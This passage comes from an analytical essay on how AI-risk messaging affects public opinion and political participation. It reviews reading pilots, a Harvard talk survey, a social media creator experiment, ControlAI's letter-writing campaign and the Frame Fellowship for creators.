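Afterwards, readers said whether the text had changed their concern about catastrophic risks from AI and their support for federal regulation. Wilson scored "less concerned" as −1, "no change" as 0, and "slightly", "moderately" and "much more concerned" as 1, 2 and 3. Wilson scored the answers on regulation the same way.

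| Text | Average time taken | Change in concern | Change in support for regulation | Share more supportive of regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 1 min 37 s | 1.52 | 1.56 | 72% |
| Literal goals | 3 min 5 s | 1.24 | 1.60 | 76% |
| The eight-year-old | 3 min 11 s | 1.36 | 1.60 | 76% |
| Gradual loss of control | 4 min 11 s | 1.88 | 2.04 | 96% |

Across all four texts, 79% of readers said they had become more concerned, and 80% more supportive of regulation. The story scored highest on both questions. The text on literal goals, which makes much the same argument as Robert Miles does with his tea robot example, raised concern least.

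Wilson doesn't claim to have found the best text, because the groups were too small. If all four texts worked equally well, chance would produce differences this large about 18% of the time for concern and 40% for regulation. The story also took the longest to read. Someone with room only for a short post might prefer the text about experts, which came second on concern and took readers about 40% as long.

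Wilson is much surer that short texts can raise concern at all, and calls that finding definitive. But the answer form had three options for "more" and one for "less". Readers who clicked at random would have reported more concern 60% of the time, with an average score of 1.0. The actual averages, 1.50 for concern and 1.70 for regulation, are much closer to that score than to zero.

Nobody asked the readers for their views beforehand, either. Just after reading a warning about AI, they had to judge how much their own views had changed, and they could easily guess which answer Wilson hoped for. Twenty of them were Wilson's friends and family, who had an extra reason to give that answer. A control group that read about something else would have shown how many people report a change whatever they read. Wilson paid about $126 to recruit the other 80 readers through the research website Prolific,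 so at that rate a control group of 20 would have cost about $31.

The pilot therefore tests only one step between reaching people and their being heard, the change in opinion, and tests it weakly. It is more useful as a guide to what a larger study should compare. Wilson wants to try the arguments as text, audio and video, and to test messages about nearer-term effects such as economic disruption. Testing those messages seems especially worthwhile, since messages about jobs came first in the Seismic Foundation's ranking and existential risk last.

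### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other harms

All four of Wilson's texts are about catastrophe, and some critics think such messages do damage even when they work. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature*: "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to this distraction objection, people have limited attention, and someone who gives it to superintelligence may have none left for a hiring program that rejects women or a chatbot that gives patients bad advice.

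Critics also make the objection about money and institutions. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out one such argument in steps:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype about AI and investment in it.
2. If it does that, it distracts from the harms AI causes today.
3. So talk of existential risk distracts from those harms.

The paper disputes both premises. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and the rush to build AI may then have made people worry about extinction, rather than the reverse. Even if talk of extinction did bring in money, that wouldn't necessarily stop anyone from dealing with present harms. But the paper accepts that technology executives could distract from those harms when they resist regulation and recommend self-regulation instead.

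In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments that tested for such distraction among 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Some participants read headlines that portrayed AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about present problems, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. The researchers preregistered all three experiments, recording their plans in advance so that they couldn't quietly switch to whichever result looked best.

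The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as biased decisions and lost jobs. People were much more worried about the immediate harms to begin with, and the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* reports that this was still true of those who had just read about existential threats.

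These experiments found no effect, but they probably had enough participants to detect a drop of six or seven percentage points in the share of worried people. Even if the researchers had split the participants into a dozen equal groups, each would have had 900 people. The experiments might have missed a smaller drop, and a few headlines are much weaker exposure than months of news coverage.

The experiments also can't fully reproduce how people get distracted in daily life. Researchers have to ask people whether they worry about biased decisions, and the question probably reminds most of them that they care. Outside a survey, they might not think about bias for weeks if every story about AI were about extinction. Hoes cautiously concluded that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

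The institutional objection needs other evidence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that Hoes and Gilardi have weakened the simple claim about individuals, but treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can leave out documented harms. Merve Hickok's complaint that AI's effects on civil rights receive too little attention also fits this objection better than the claim about individuals. A committee with time for only three hearings has to choose what to cover, and it could devote all three to one kind of risk even if every voter cared about both.

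The result is fairly reassuring for people who make videos, because a film about extinction probably won't make viewers care less about biased software. It may still be the wrong film for people who have never thought about AI policy, since most of them worry more about harms they can already picture.

### An evening at Harvard

On March 11, 2026, about 180 people came to a talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, the president of MIRI and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised objections that colleagues and AI safety people had suggested. For example, Kestin asked whether language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience then had 13 minutes for questions.

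*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers people gave just before and just after the event. The main question was how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, assuming that AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven probability ranges. The average estimate among the 89 people who answered both surveys rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

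The change looks larger in the paper's abstract because the median (the middle answer) went from 50% to 70%. But the median could only move from one range to the next, here from 40–60% to 60–80%, and a few people near the middle can cause such a jump. Of the 89 people in the audience, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it.

| How much they had heard about the subject before | People | Went up | Stayed the same | Went down | Average change, in points |
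|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

One more person had heard nothing at all. The talk changed newcomers' opinions most, which makes sense because people who already knew the argument had less to learn. None of the ten experts went up, and two went down. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to judge the objections Kestin raised, but they rightly treat two people as weak evidence.

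The pattern has another possible explanation. People rated their earlier familiarity only after the talk, so those who had just learned a lot might have rated it low, and those who heard nothing new might have rated it high. Asking the question before the talk would have avoided this problem.

The larger weakness is the lack of a control group. Some people might have changed their answers because they had an hour to think about the question. Others may have felt pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard, although the survey was anonymous. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If people who disliked the talk were more likely to skip the second one, the average rise is too high. Both authors were also on stage, and one of them had come to persuade the audience.

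That audience was unusual from the start. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers answered a similar question that did not assume unimpeded companies. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the Harvard audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 national poll, 70% of voters agreed with the same statement, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Agreement in the audience rose to 96% after the talk, a net gain of about two people. Strong agreement had more room to rise, and about 11 more people agreed strongly than before.

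The newcomers also became more confident in their estimates, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, more than any other group. Kestin and Soares see the link between higher estimates and higher confidence as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. But both could also rise because people heard an hour of argument led by one side's best-known advocate, and newcomers are the least able to tell whether a strong objection is missing.

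Who attends also matters. Of the 89 people at the university lecture, 64 came from outside academia and only four were undergraduates. But only 16 had heard little or nothing about existential risk from AI, while 42 had heard a great deal or considered themselves experts. An organiser who wanted to repeat the 12-point change would have to attract more of the people who showed it.

Like Wilson's pilot, the study measured only opinion. The surveys included no question about what people planned to do, and the second survey came too soon to show whether the change in opinion would last a week.

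### Five creators and a biweekly quiz

The field experiment by Chmel and colleagues is better suited to finding out what lasts and what people do. It began in August 2024, with 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 who regularly used Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. The researchers recommended five creators to most of them, using an algorithm to match the creators to each person's tastes. Nearly all the videos were short, often about a minute long. There were three sets of creators, and each person got recommendations from only one:

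- Lifestyle creators made videos about things like food, fashion and celebrities. A programme called the Better Internet Initiative paid them to add about ten educational videos each on climate, democracy, the economy or health. About 20% of their videos were political.
- Political creators covered news and current affairs from a progressive and often partisan point of view. About 77% of their videos were political.
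- Non-political creators served as a placebo, to show what happens when people simply watch more social media.

Another group received short summaries of the programme's policy messages by text and email every two weeks, making them roughly like newsletter readers. A control group received nothing.

The researchers also varied how strongly they encouraged people to watch. Some people got only the recommendations. Others could also earn a dollar for each creator they followed. The rest could earn $20 every two weeks, nine times in all, by answering a quiz about the creators' videos. The questions avoided politics so that the quiz itself wouldn't teach people about it.

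Recommendation alone had a small effect. It raised a combined measure of viewing by about 30% as much as the quizzes did, and adding a dollar per follow left the effect about the same. When the researchers later tested what people remembered from the videos, the control group got only about 8% of the answers right. Recommendations without the quizzes raised that by about five percentage points, and the quizzes raised it by about 40 points.

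The quizzes cost a lot more. Participants earned the bonus 63% of the time, or about $113 each, and watched roughly 60 short videos. The AI 2027 film cost eleven cents per hour of viewing, so $113 would have bought about a thousand hours. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the film's viewers had chosen to watch it, while the researchers were paying for attention from people who hadn't chosen the videos. But no campaign could afford to reach millions of people this way.

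Chmel and colleagues base their political conclusions on the quiz groups, who had a financial reason to pay attention, and report the results for recommendation alone in an appendix. The table's figures for creators therefore come from the quiz groups, and each is a difference from the control group.

| Measure | Lifestyle creators | Political creators | Non-political creators | Texts and emails |
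|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about current politics, just before the election | +10 points | +19 points | +5 points | +4 points |
| Liberal policy views, just before the election | +0.05 | +0.03 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| Gave to at least one liberal cause, in January | +13 points | +8.5 points | +6 points | +5 points |
| Political participation, just before the election | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.01 | +0.04 |
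| Political participation, in January | −0.02 | −0.01 | +0.07 | +0.06 |

The figures for views and participation are in standard deviations, which measure how widely people differ. A rise of 0.1 would move someone from the middle of a group to ahead of about 54% of it.

The gain in knowledge is the clearest result. Before the election, the control group got 43% of the questions right, and the political creators' followers got 62%. The questions weren't about the sponsored videos, so the followers had either picked up news from the creators or become more interested in news generally. By January the gain had shrunk to 14 points, which is still large.

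The effect on policy views is smaller and less certain. Followers of the lifestyle and political creators did not clearly differ from the control group. They differed clearly only from the placebo group, which became slightly more conservative, probably because its members spent more time on social media during a campaign in which right-wing content was doing well. Just before the election, followers of both kinds of creator were 0.12 to 0.15 standard deviations more liberal than the placebo group, but the difference had disappeared by January. After correcting for the large number of outcomes they tested, the researchers put the chance that the findings on attitudes are false positives as high as 30%.

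The effect on donations held up better. In January, each participant could divide $100 among up to two of ten charities. In the control group, 61% gave to at least one liberal cause, compared with 74% of those who had followed the lifestyle creators. The researchers provided the money and paid out 50 of the allocations, chosen at random. Choosing where that money goes is a better test of opinion than answering a survey question, but a poor test of whether people would give up their own money or a free evening.

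The researchers found no significant change in voter registration, turnout, protests or other political activities in any group. The sample was large enough to rule out all but small increases, of up to about 0.1 standard deviations.

The lifestyle creators changed people's policy views about as much as the political creators did, with about a quarter as many political videos. Their followers also found them more trustworthy. If that holds for AI, a cooking channel that occasionally mentions it might persuade more people per video on the subject than a channel devoted to it. But all the creators who covered politics were progressive, and they discussed familiar issues such as health costs and the minimum wage, which are easier to work into a cooking video than loss of control over AI.

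Two of the researchers came from the organisation behind the Better Internet Initiative, which had an interest in a favourable result. They helped design the experiment and interpret its results but had no access to the data. The initiative is unlikely to have wanted the finding on participation.

### From opinion to participation

The studies cover very different parts of the chain from reach to being heard, and none of them tests the last link.

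| Study | Links it tests | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson | Opinion, from people's own account of how they had changed | Readers of four different texts |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Opinion, as concern about immediate and existential risks | People who saw different headlines |
| Kestin and Soares | Opinion, with one question about priorities | The same people about an hour apart |
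| Chmel and colleagues | Reach, knowledge, opinion, salience and action | Random groups, including one that got nothing |

A change of opinion can matter even if nobody new takes part, because people who already vote may vote differently, as young men did in the study of Joe Rogan's audience. In the creator experiment, the political creators' followers were about six percentage points more likely than the placebo group to report voting for Kamala Harris, but no more likely to vote. The researchers are cautious about this figure because they found no similar effect in the races for Congress. A film about AI could similarly lead some regular voters to prefer a candidate who supports AI regulation. It could also change poll results, which lawmakers read.

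Changing people's opinions doesn't necessarily lead more people, or different people, to write, comment or turn up. To act, people also have to know where to send their opinion, find the time, and believe that it might make a difference. Chmel and colleagues found that the creators taught people about politics and moved some of their views. But they found no significant change in people's belief that they could bring about political change, and no systematic change in which issues people considered most important. That confidence and those priorities may matter most for whether people act.

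Some of the sponsored videos urged viewers to vote or register, so a lack of encouragement doesn't fully explain the result. But 85% of the participants had already registered when the study began, and national turnout in 2024 was close to a modern record, so most people whom a video might have persuaded to vote were probably going to vote anyway. Participation in a consultation on an AI rule has much more room to rise, because almost nobody responds to one. Sending an email is also much easier than going to a protest. The experiment therefore gives campaigners good reason to doubt that persuasion alone will produce action, but it doesn't show that a video with a simple, specific request would fail.

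A campaign may also gain more from people who already agree with it than from new converts. In an invented example, 100,000 people watch a video about AI, and half of them were already worried. In a given month, 1% of worried people write to a lawmaker, compared with 0.2% of everyone else. If the video makes another 6,000 people worried, they will send about 48 more letters that month. If it changes nobody's mind but gives the 50,000 worried viewers an address and a draft, and their rate rises to 1.5%, they will send 250 more. Polls show that most Americans already want the government to keep AI under human control, so a campaign would have many people to ask.

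The two approaches could also bring in different people. The extra 250 letters would all come from people who were already worried, some of whom may have written before, while the 48 would come from people who had only just started to worry. A campaign that wanted the most letters would add the address and the draft, but one that wanted lawmakers to hear from new people might have to accept fewer letters.

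When Chmel and colleagues checked participants' answers against voter records, they found that 28% had reported voting when they hadn't, and people may well overreport sending letters too. To separate the effect of a video from the effect of a request, researchers could randomly assign people to see an AI video with a request to write to a lawmaker, the same video without the request, or an unrelated video, then count the letters each group actually sends. They would also need to ask participants at the start whether they had ever contacted a lawmaker, to learn whether any of the letters came from someone new.

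## ControlAI: from watching a video to writing to a lawmaker

ControlAI, a British campaign group run by Andrea Miotti, wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence worldwide. Its staff brief lawmakers, and it pays creators to bring the subject to a wider public. It already directs people from videos to a form for writing to their lawmakers, but it has no control group to show who would have written anyway. ControlAI has published figures for several of these steps, so outsiders can follow its viewers a bit further than those of the AI 2027 film.

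### One viewer's route through the campaign

People who like popular science but have never thought about AI policy are unlikely to come across ControlAI's own YouTube channel, which has about 8,000 views. But they might well watch SciShow, Hank Green's science channel. A SciShow episode that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million views, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Together, that episode and the paid collaboration that brought 1.6 million views had about 425 times as many views as ControlAI's whole channel.

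A creator can take ControlAI's money without sharing its views. Green told the newspaper that he wants his viewers to hear a range of opinions about AI, and that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". If the nurse looked up Green's own views, she might end up less worried than ControlAI hoped.

Suppose the episode does worry the nurse, and she follows a link to ControlAI's form. ControlAI's *Take Action* offers Americans a tool that drafts a message, which ControlAI then sends to their senators. The British version finds a person's MP and drafts an email asking the MP to sign ControlAI's campaign statement, supposedly in less than a minute. *How You Can Help* offers a three-step tool with a choice of email, letter or phone call, and estimates that it takes one to three minutes. The nurse doesn't have to know who her senators are, find their addresses or think of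 anything to write.

If she joins the mailing list, she will get the same request again. In the newsletter issue *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, Bilge (2026) covered a report, denied by OpenAI, that the company had dismantled the team that checks whether its models are too dangerous. After two paragraphs, Bilge asked worried readers to contact their lawmakers. The link is labelled with the issue, so ControlAI can presumably count how many people reach the form from each one.

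The later requests take more time. MicroCommit, another ControlAI tool, gives people a five-minute task every week. ControlAI also invites Americans to join a local Citizens Chapter. Amadori, who works on the campaign, describes the chapters as volunteer groups that raise public awareness and meet their federal representatives to brief them about extinction risk. By that point the nurse would be doing much the same job as ControlAI's staff. ControlAI hasn't published how many people get that far.

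### How many people write

*ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Miotti, 2026) counts more than 160,000 messages from more than 30,000 people to American and British lawmakers between December 2024 and January 2026, or about five messages each. An American who wrote twice to each of their two senators and their representative would account for six messages. The number of people is therefore a better measure of participation than the number of messages, though ControlAI tends to advertise the latter.

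By June 2026, ControlAI's page about its American work listed more than 195,000 messages. This total may include British messages, but they would make little difference, because British subscribers had sent only a little over 10,000 emails by May. ControlAI didn't update the number of people who had written, so the additional 35,000 messages could have come from about 6,600 new people, at about five each, or entirely from people who had written before.

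Fewer than one view in a hundred led someone to contact a lawmaker, even if all 30,000 people came from the two videos with 1.6 and 1.8 million views. The real rate must be lower, because Miotti counts 14 videos with creators, and some people surely found the form through the newsletter or a friend. A low rate isn't necessarily a failure, since hardly anyone writes to a lawmaker about AI in a normal month. But the rate depends on what the video asks people to do.

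### A video that only asked for emails

The YouTube channel Siliconversations made a video solely to get viewers to email their representatives. It reportedly led to 2,000 emails from 80,000 views, or one email for every 40 views. ControlAI also worked with Rational Animations, a much bigger channel, on a video about AI risk. That video got far more views but reportedly led to fewer emails.

If the Rational Animations video had a million views, for example, fewer than 2,000 emails would be less than one per 500 views. The likely reason for the difference is that Siliconversations repeated the request, while a viewer of a general film about AI risk can easily enjoy it and miss a link at the end. This fits the creator experiment by Chmel and colleagues, in which people learned about politics without becoming more active.

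But the comparison is second-hand. Someone trying to measure creators' impact heard it from people at ControlAI and repeated it in a forum comment, without saying how many emails Rational Animations led to. The 2.5% rate for Siliconversations also counts emails, not people. If each person wrote to two senators, only 1,000 people took part, or 1.25% of views.

The channels differ in other ways too. A small channel may have more loyal viewers, who are more willing to do what the host asks. People who click on a video about emailing politicians have shown some interest in doing so, and many were probably worried about AI already. Rational Animations may have reached more people who had never heard of the problem, some of whom might act years later.

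ControlAI could test this fairly cheaply because it already pays for videos. It could pick ten channels of similar size, ask five at random to make a whole video about writing to a lawmaker, ask the other five to add the request to an ordinary explainer, and give each channel its own link. Ten channels are too few to detect a small difference, but they would probably be enough to detect one as large as people describe.

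### 125 parliamentarians in 16 months

Emails help ControlAI only if they influence lawmakers, and the best evidence on that comes from Britain. In May 2026, lgonza and a co-author assessed the British campaign on the Effective Altruism Forum. They acknowledge an "obvious potential conflict of interest" because both belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and whose founders include some ControlAI staff. ControlAI supplied the data on its campaign and had a chance to comment on the draft. The assessment recommends that donors give ControlAI more money.

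ControlAI started approaching British parliamentarians in December 2024, with about three staff working on it and no existing contacts in Parliament. By May 5, 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed its statement. Of these, 93 sat in Westminster, split almost equally between MPs and members of the House of Lords, and the other 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

Politicians usually signed after meeting ControlAI's staff. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reports that staff gave 126 of the first 140 introductory briefings directly to parliamentarians and the other 14 to aides alone. About 48.5% of the politicians who weren't already supporters signed after a meeting. lgonza reports more than 160 meetings. If each was with a different politician who had not yet signed, the meetings would have produced about 78 signatures,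 or 62% of the total.

ControlAI's roughly 50,000 British subscribers had sent more than 10,000 emails. The assessment credits these emails alone with about five to ten of the 125 signatures (4% to 8%), or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. At that rate, the 2,000 emails from the Siliconversations video would have produced one or two signatures if they had all gone to British MPs.

This share may slightly understate the letter-writers' influence. Members of the House of Lords have no constituents, and the British form is for writing to MPs. Only about 46 of the signatories were MPs, so if all five to ten attributed to emails were among them, emails account for 11% to 22% of the MPs who signed. Most of the emails came in the second half of 2025 or later. They might also have made some MPs more willing to meet ControlAI's staff, in which case those MPs' signatures would be attributed to the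 meetings.

However, nobody has explained how ControlAI decided that an email had led a lawmaker to sign. *Superintelligent AI*, the campaign's home page, lists thousands of messages from "people like you" as one reason more than 125 British lawmakers support the campaign. That may well be true, but a visitor would probably guess that messages led to more than 4% to 8% of the signatures.

Some of the signatories might also have been persuaded without ControlAI. The campaign group PauseAI UK had its members email their MPs about an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments, and 60 parliamentarians had signed the letter by August 2025. Des Browne, a former defence secretary, signed it and has also endorsed ControlAI's campaign.

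### What the signatories agreed to

The statement says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and heads of AI companies want the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, and that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. It asks the government to keep its promise to introduce binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems.

lgonza and the co-author rate this as a demanding request, because it is public, specific and somewhat controversial. It seems less demanding than that. A signatory endorses the point about security but only notes that other people have warned of extinction. The statement also doesn't ask for a ban on superintelligence, which is what ControlAI's American supporters ask their officials to support. A Labour MP could sign it mainly to hold the government to its own promise.

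A critic has accused ControlAI's leaders of deception and of deliberately mixing up existential risk with other issues. Miotti replied with a list of public statements about extinction going back to 2023, and asked the critic for examples. The statement that lawmakers signed mentions extinction in its first sentence, so they can't have missed the subject. It is harder to say how many of them share ControlAI's view of extinction risk. By lgonza's count, the briefings had led to 20 public statements about extinction risk from superintelligence.

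The campaign has had some effect in Parliament. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence and extinction risk in January 2026. In March, the MP Alex Sobel proposed amending a cybersecurity bill to let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The amendment was drafted with ControlAI's input, and 11 MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. The House of Commons had not yet considered it when the assessment came out in May.

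These are real signs that lawmakers listened to ControlAI's staff. It's much less clear that they listened to the people who wrote to them, since nothing published about the debates or the amendment connects either one to the emails.

### Comparing the campaign with others

To judge whether 125 signatures is a lot, lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. The table shows the three most useful comparisons. The second-to-last column shows each campaign's signatures divided by how long it ran and by its estimated number of parliamentary staff.

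| Campaign | Signatures | Length | Parliamentary staff | Signatures per staff member per year | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | About 3 | 31 | Briefings |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 | 5.5 years | 1–2 | 22–45 | Pressure from constituents |
| People's Pledge, for an EU referendum | 87 | 12 months | 3–5 | 17–29 | Public pressure and local referendums |
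| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 10–20 | 6–12 | Mass letter-writing and a coalition |

lgonza and the co-author conclude that briefings produce more signatures per staff member than pressure from constituents. Their own numbers don't quite support this. If Zero Hour had one parliamentary staff member, it did better than ControlAI, and if it had two, it did worse. Zero Hour also had more than 75,000 registered supporters and a subject that Parliament already took seriously, so its staff had an easier job.

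The Big Ask does worst by this measure, but it got a law passed. Friends of the Earth launched it in May 2005 with the singer Thom Yorke, and about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs. More than 100 organisations joined the coalition, and 412 MPs, or 64% of the House of Commons, signed a motion in favour of binding climate legislation. The government included a bill in its programme 18 months after the launch, and it became the Climate Change Act in 2008.

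Signing such a motion commits an MP to very little, so 412 signatures aren't worth three times as much as ControlAI's 125. The number of letters may matter more. The Big Ask had about 310 letter-writers per MP, while ControlAI's British supporters had sent about 15 emails per MP. If letters only start to matter once an MP's office gets hundreds of them, ControlAI's supporters haven't yet sent enough emails to show whether they work.

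Nobody can separate the effect of those letters from that of the coalition, or from most politicians' existing acceptance that climate change was a problem. ControlAI had to explain superintelligence to people who had often never heard of it, and a half-hour meeting is better for that than a short email. Briefings may be the right way to win the first hundred lawmakers, and letters may become more useful when a government has to decide whether to spend time on a bill.

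### Industry meetings with ministers

ControlAI mostly briefs backbench MPs and peers, while AI companies talk to the ministers who make policy. lgonza and a co-author checked official records of ministers' meetings from October 2024 to December 2025 and found at least 530 meetings about AI with companies and other groups in favour of AI, but only about one with ControlAI.

They counted 350 meetings at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI, and 314 were of this kind. They put the ratio there at 8.7 industry voices for each non-industry voice, but they also give a total of 28 non-industry voices, which would make it about 11 to 1. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind accounted for 37 meetings.

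A minister for technology has good reasons to meet technology companies, so the ratio doesn't prove that they have too much influence. The comparison with ControlAI is also uneven, since MPs don't have to disclose their meetings and nobody knows how often companies brief them. But the ratio is a fairly direct measure of who takes part, and a viewer's email to an MP doesn't change it. It would change only if the MP took the matter to a minister, or if enough MPs threatened the government's majority.

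ControlAI's own briefings also do little to change the mix of people lawmakers hear from, because they add only a small group of professional campaigners. Those campaigners may represent what many members of the public want, but they aren't members of the public who have started to take part in AI policy.

### Whether letters influence lawmakers

The best evidence that letters and calls can work comes from experiments in Michigan and New Hampshire. Researchers randomly chose which state legislators would hear from constituents, then looked at how the legislators voted. Contact increased support for what the constituents wanted by 12% in Michigan and 20% in New Hampshire. Because the choice was random, the legislators who were contacted should have been no more sympathetic to begin with than the others.

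It would be rash to expect the same from the U.S. Senate, because senators represent far more people. A member of New Hampshire's lower house represents fewer than 4,000 people, a British MP about 100,000, and a senator nearly seven million on average. Ten emails on one subject that would stand out to a New Hampshire representative would go unnoticed in a senator's office.

Evidence about Congress comes mainly from asking the people who work there. In a survey by the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that works with congressional offices, about 70% of offices said that fewer than 50 personalised messages could get an undecided member to consider doing what the writers asked. This is weak evidence that messages change what members do, because a member can consider a request without acting on it, and few offices would admit to ignoring their constituents. The figure also applies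 only to undecided members, though on superintelligence that may be most of them.

Staff prefer personal letters to form letters. By one estimate, up to 90% of messages to legislators are templates to which people only add their names. Offices treat the effort of writing a letter from scratch as a sign of how much the person cares, and such a letter is more likely to reach the member. Officials also have reason to be wary of identical messages because some campaigns have sent comments in people's names without their knowledge.

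Few good studies compare the two kinds of letter, however. In a 2015 dissertation on letters to Congress, Abernathy tested several things that might make them more effective and found mostly no effect. Some offices have no good way of passing on what constituents write.

ControlAI's form makes writing quick, so it probably produces a lot of near-identical messages. Other groups try to get more variety. The Future of Life Institute lets people edit a drafted message in *Contact your legislator*, then sends it for them and forwards any reply. The Center for AI Safety's *Reach Your Officials About AI* gives people a draft based on the issues they say matter most to them. PauseAI's *Email builder* takes more work, because PauseAI tells people to explain why they care and to mention recent news about AI policy, especially local news.

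A form letter can also spread a campaign's mistakes. In September 2026, the environmental group Food & Water Watch drafted the letter in its *Ban Artificial Superintelligence* to support a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Anyone who sends the letter unedited misspells Anthropic twice and describes the bill as "to be introduced soon", although the text above the form says that Sanders and Casar have introduced it. The letter does name a bill, which helps because congressional staff can act on "support this bill" much more easily than on "do something about superintelligence".

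Whether a campaign should offer a quick form or ask people to write their own letters depends on how many people would do each and how much weight offices give each kind of message, and nobody has those numbers. Suppose 1,000 viewers would send a ready-made message but only 50 would write their own. Asking for personal letters would be better only if an office gave each one more than 20 times as much weight. Timing also matters, because staff often report only the issues that brought in the most mail in a given period. A popular video helps with this because its viewers write within days of each other, but 2,000 emails spread evenly across the Senate would be only 20 per senator.

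### Letters as a guide to public opinion

Letters could also help by correcting what lawmakers believe about the public. In 1963, Miller and Stokes compared American voters' views with what their representatives thought those views were, and found that the two were often only weakly related. The correlation (1 is a perfect match, 0 is no relation) was 0.63 for civil rights, which was widely debated at the time, but only 0.19 for foreign affairs and 0.17 for social welfare. Superintelligence is probably closer to foreign affairs in this respect, because few voters bring it up.

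Research on Congress has found that members' perceptions of what their district wants are skewed towards the people who contact the office or give money. If most of the letters about AI came from men who work in technology, a senator could conclude that nobody else was worried. Yet in the survey by Eom and colleagues, women were more likely than men to call AI very or extremely risky for society.

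A poll avoids this problem because it includes people who would never write. In another experiment, state legislators who received poll results for their own districts were much more likely to vote in line with their constituents' opinion. A campaign that mainly wants lawmakers to know what the public thinks might do better to pay for local polls. Letters are more useful for showing how much people care, since it's hard to tell from a poll who mildly agrees and who would write to a senator about it.

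### Who the letter-writers are

There are no public data on the age, sex, occupation, income or earlier political involvement of the 30,000 people who used ControlAI's form to write to lawmakers. The group has published a breakdown of the lawmakers it briefed (42% MPs, 35% peers and 22% members of the devolved legislatures), but not of the people who used the form. The assessment of the British campaign doesn't cover their backgrounds either, although lgonza and the co-author plan to look at volunteers' experience later.

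The only clue is that about three-quarters of the people on the mailing list live in the United States and one-quarter in Britain. The writers' other characteristics must depend partly on which creators ControlAI pays. An audience like Janet Oganah's, which is mostly women, would probably send a different mix of letters from the mostly male audience of a technology channel. But the people who write may not resemble the audience they came from. If only one viewer in a hundred writes, those who do could easily be people who already write to politicians about other things.

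ControlAI probably has people's addresses or postcodes, since its form needs them to find each person's representative. Census figures for those areas would show whether the letters come mainly from rich cities. Postcodes wouldn't distinguish the nurse in Ohio from a programmer on the same street, so the form would also have to include optional questions, such as what people do for a living and whether they have contacted a lawmaker before.

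## Paid creators: the Frame Fellowship and the industry's counter-campaign

ControlAI pays established channels to make a video or carry a sponsored episode. The Frame Fellowship, a residential programme in San Francisco, supports creators for weeks at a time while they learn to cover AI. Political groups backed by the AI industry also pay creators, often to say that the United States must stay ahead of China. Both sides can reach people who would never look for a video about AI policy, but those people may not know who paid for the message or who wrote it.

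### The Frame Fellowship

Austin Chen proposed a fellowship at Mox for twenty creators, lasting three months. He went on to co-found a smaller programme, Frame, which picked 11 fellows from more than 150 applicants and ran from January to March 2026, according to his co-founder's account, *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*. The co-founder had already organised creator campaigns with AI safety groups, including one that got more than 2.5 million views through five creators, and had concluded that the field mainly lacked people who could do this work.

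The Frame Fellowship offered eight weeks of housing, meals and production support, plus flights and a stipend, according to its notice for applicants. Robert Miles and the AI in Context team were among the mentors. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the fellows included former climate activists and someone who had recently moved over from BookTok, TikTok's book community, and that most were new to the vocabulary of AI safety. During the programme, 60% of what they published had to be about AI's effects on society. Workplace automation and human extinction both counted, and the rule didn't require fellows to reach a particular conclusion.

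The fellows made more than 260 pieces, which drew an estimated 7 million views over the eight weeks. That is about three pieces a week from each fellow, with an average of 27,000 views per piece. The AI 2027 film has had more views than all of them combined. Many fellows grew their audiences two to twelve times over, but some of those audiences were small. One fellow, for example, is listed with 6,000 followers.

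The co-founder also says that fellows started protests, built tools for contacting policymakers, and set up communities that gained more than 100 sign-ups in their first week. These activities are much closer to participation than views are, but the co-founder doesn't say how many people used the tools or came to the protests.

### What a new messenger could change

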